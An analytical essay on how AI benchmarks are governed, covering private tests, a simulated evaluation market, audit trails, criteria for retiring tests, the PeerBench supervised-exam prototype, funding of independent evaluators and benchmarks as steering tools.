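The simplest defence against training on a test is to keep its questions private. The organisers run each model themselves and publish only the score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that this gives one organisation control over who can take the test, when it changes and how answers are scored. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for longer, as they probably did in FrontierMath.

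Keeping a test secret doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually recognising the chest drains doctors had put in to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance dropped by more than 20%. A private set of similar X-rays would have had the same flaw.

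*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how private tests might affect a whole market. The simulation, built mainly at Stanford, has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models make decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, while the customers and media follow fixed rules. In other runs, all decisions follow fixed rules.

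Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). In each of 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, customers choose models, and funders decide whom to back, which affects the next round's budgets. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of the six abilities plus some noise. Customers' satisfaction is also a weighted sum of the abilities, but with weights that reflect their own needs. The gap between the two shows how far a benchmark overpromises or underpromises:

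gap = published score − customer satisfaction

When Dave and colleagues made all 13 benchmarks private in their simulation, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It can widen because a simulated private test doesn't weight the abilities exactly as the public one does. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge, and a public medical test weights them 0.35 and 0.65. The model gets 60.5 on the public test, but 65 on a private version that weights them equally. Its customers are as satisfied as before, so if the public score already overstated their satisfaction, the gap grows by 4.5 points.

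This result depends on the assumption about weights. When the private tests kept the public weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the rule-based runs, nearly all of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently rather than from developers building different models. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether private tests influence development.

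Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and stress that it doesn't predict any real market. Organisers could easily test one hypothesis by checking, before they replace a public test with a private one, whether the new questions draw on the same mix of abilities as the old ones.

### Showing how a score came about

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and private benchmarks. Whoever publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for them.

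That extra score can show a difference between models that are tied on a leaderboard. Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have hidden requirements, and two models each solve 400 tasks, which gives both a score of 80%. If the first solves 30 of the faulty tasks and the second solves 70, then on the 420 sound tasks the first scores 88% and the second 79%.

The main cost is labour, since experts have to examine the tasks one by one. OpenAI paid for such reviews of two coding benchmarks but didn't publish the verdicts on individual tasks, so other developers can't use the reviews to calculate a second score.

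An audit trail also doesn't stop anyone from advertising an unreliable score. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note beside it about evidence of memorisation. It also reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing the test or giving any rival's result.

Buyers may be better placed than regulators to enforce the rule. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. If large customers ignored scores without an audit trail, developers would have a good reason to provide one.

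### Retiring worn-out tests

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, suggest when and how to withdraw a test. They list seven warning signs, including saturation and contamination. The other five are:

- **Statistical bias:** a model can score well by always giving the commonest answer.
- **Wrong answers in the key:** one study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, and in about 6.5% of MMLU questions overall.
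- **An obsolete task:** BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, gives unscrambling words the same weight as reasoning about causes.
- **Outdated assumptions:** a test of finding one fact in a long document says little about products that have to combine several.
- **Changed meanings:** words or social conventions have moved on since people labelled the data.

To retire a test, somebody first assesses it, then publishes a report with reasons, a timetable and a replacement, and finally notifies users. A test with correctable faults could lose only its bad questions. If the authors no longer maintain the test or refuse to act, a government agency or industry group could retire it, and the authors could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired safety tests, and that companies selling models in the EU update their documents when the list changes.

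This would take fairly little work, because the list could rely on published criticism. But San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, so a developer and a regulator could disagree for months about whether a test is saturated. In a sample report, they also retire the original SWE-bench and recommend SWE-bench Verified instead, but OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within a year. Because replacements can stop being useful this quickly, an official list could easily fall behind.

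San Joaquin and colleagues go too far when they suggest keeping models off the market because their developers used a retired test. Old tests still help researchers compare models across years. A safety test that every recent model passes is also worth running, because a new model's failure would be cause for concern.

### Exams with supervision

Wohnig and colleagues want AI tests to work more like university entrance exams, with secret questions, identical conditions and supervision. Their prototype, PeerBench, lets a community write the questions. A contributor submits a test along with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later changes to it. Registered models answer the questions, and at least three reviewers rate the test from −1 to 2. PeerBench continually retires old tests, then publishes them with the models' answers so that anyone can check them.

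A test's weight in the final score depends on its rating and its author's reputation:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation/100

The reputation term, reputation/100, can't exceed 2, and the weight can't fall below zero. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rate at zero. A contributor with a reputation of zero would need a rating of about 0.86 to get the same weight. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as provisional.

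A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the final consensus. This discourages careless or malicious reviews, but it also penalises a reviewer who is the only one to notice a wrong answer. Publishing old tests lets others confirm the mistake, but only after the test has counted towards the rankings.

A more basic problem is when to test each model. Developers run their own models, so they see every question their models are asked. If PeerBench tests a new model immediately, the developer may already have seen some of the questions when an earlier model was tested. Testing all models at once on new questions is fairer, but developers have to wait for the next session, and scores from different sessions are harder to compare. PeerBench plans to do both and currently favours immediate testing.

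Wohnig and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation could run the exams, funded by entry fees and public money. They would keep open benchmarks for practice, which answers the objection that secret exams would slow research. Supervised exams seem most worthwhile when people use the scores to make important decisions, such as whether a hospital can use a model.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses

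The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test other companies' models, published minimum conditions for independent evaluation in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says these require evaluators to have enough computing power and time, and to be able to put their own questions to the model, choose their methods and decide how to present the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, under the Forum's rules, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the outcome.

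These conditions don't stop a developer from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. Because donations are too small and unpredictable, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which the leading developers would contribute. But it would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, which would leave developers collectively in charge of paying their evaluators. To prevent that, an independent board would have to control the money.

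Finding evaluators may be harder than paying them. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would be testing. A rule that made them wait several years before becoming evaluators would protect their independence but leave even fewer people available.

Governments can pay evaluators without using developers' money. A LessWrong commenter estimated that FrontierMath cost at most $2 million, so even a modest public budget could buy several tests of that size. A network set up in November 2024 to work on AI safety has ten members, including Britain, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU. It has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and now concentrates on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

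Government evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and they can't publish everything they learn. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes openness the default and recommends that other evaluators be able to repeat a test where feasible. UK AISI's account of the network's discussions notes an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test.

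### A say for the people affected

Taking part in an evaluation doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led a 2025 test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for it and translated data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that Kenya ran a model.

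Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. Evaluators were at most partly independent when they designed a test but didn't control the computing power, money and model access it needed. Inviting people to write questions is therefore not enough if they can't repeat the test or publish the results without permission. Giving them computing power and long-term funding would cost more, but they could then test whatever they thought mattered.

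Benchmarks designed without consulting users can miss what those users need, as has happened in medicine. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a study that compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks they wanted most urgently had no benchmark.

The most vocal groups in a consultation may not be typical, and users can't easily ask for something they have never seen an AI system do. Still, asking clinicians which tasks they need help with before writing a medical test takes little effort, and it is hard to see a good reason to skip it.

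### When a test passes for a standard

Companies and officials often talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, warn that this gives company expertise an authority it hasn't earned. A standards body normally brings together manufacturers, users and regulators, who have to reach some form of agreement, whereas a company can write an evaluation on its own and publish it immediately.

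In most fields, people first agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the test comes first and replaces the agreement. A company that publishes a test of child safety or political bias can then appear to be an expert on those subjects, when its expertise is in building models. Abdu and Jacobs want specialists in the relevant harm, and the people affected by it, to help decide what is acceptable before anyone writes a test.

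Companies can also influence conventional standard-setting. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that firms have promoted complicated standards to keep out competitors, and that groups of private companies have bypassed wider consultation since around the 1980s. Reaching agreement is slow, too, and models can saturate a benchmark before a committee approves its wording. A committee could avoid this problem by agreeing on a goal, such as a limit on how often a medical chatbot misses an emergency, and letting evaluators replace the questions as needed.

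The Joint Research Centre's review covers about 100 studies and groups the problems with benchmarks into nine kinds, including poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming, a narrow focus on English text, and dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It concludes that benchmarks can't yet provide most of the safety assurance that policymakers want from them.

The review also warns regulators not to choose a benchmark for its citation count, since a test can become popular by accident. ImageNet's contest, for example, gained much of its authority from its unexpected success. The review favours standardising how people judge a benchmark's trustworthiness over standardising the benchmarks themselves. This would leave room for new tests while still exposing bad ones.

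### Neutral tests or an open choice of direction?

Governance could aim to make benchmarks neutral, so that they measure AI without steering it. This goal is reasonable in some respects. An auditor can determine whether an answer key is correct, whether questions have leaked and whether every developer had the same access, because these are questions of fact that don't depend on what AI should be for.

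The choice of what to test can't be neutral in this way. Giving mathematics and contract drafting equal weight in a benchmark is as much a judgment about their importance as weighting them 0.8 and 0.2. Dave and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their simulation, in which the mix of benchmarks helped determine where private tests made the gap worse. Abolishing public benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem, because each developer would still choose its own internal tests, and outsiders would know even less about them.

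Some financial benchmarks are openly designed to steer investment. In 2019 the EU added two kinds of climate index to its Benchmarks Regulation. The stricter kind, the Paris-aligned index, must start with greenhouse gas emissions per euro invested at least 50% below those of the market it covers, and cut them by an average of at least 7% a year. If the market figure is 200 tonnes per million euros, the index can start at no more than 100 tonnes, and a steady 7% cut brings that to 93 after a year. Investors who don't share this goal can choose a different fund.

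A health ministry could do something similar by paying for a test of the tasks clinicians most want help with, and publishing how much each task counts and why. Developers would probably ignore the test unless they stood to gain from doing well on it. DARPA's speech contests mattered to researchers because grants depended on the results. A ministry could promise to buy the best-scoring model that met a safety requirement.

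Open steering can also serve a government's political aims. Abdu and Jacobs point to the Trump administration's 2025 order against "woke AI" and to its AI policy plan, which calls for evaluations to help ensure that AI reflects "American values". Publishing a test's aims lets people argue about them, even if the aims are bad. That is harder when a company presents its own priorities as a measure of general intelligence.

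Openly choosing which capabilities to encourage, with independent checks on accuracy, is therefore a better goal than neutrality. Several sponsors with different aims would also be safer than one official benchmark, as business schools' competing rankings suggest. But developers could then advertise only the tests they did well on. Sponsors could limit this by agreeing that a company may advertise its score on any of their tests only if it publishes its scores on all of them.
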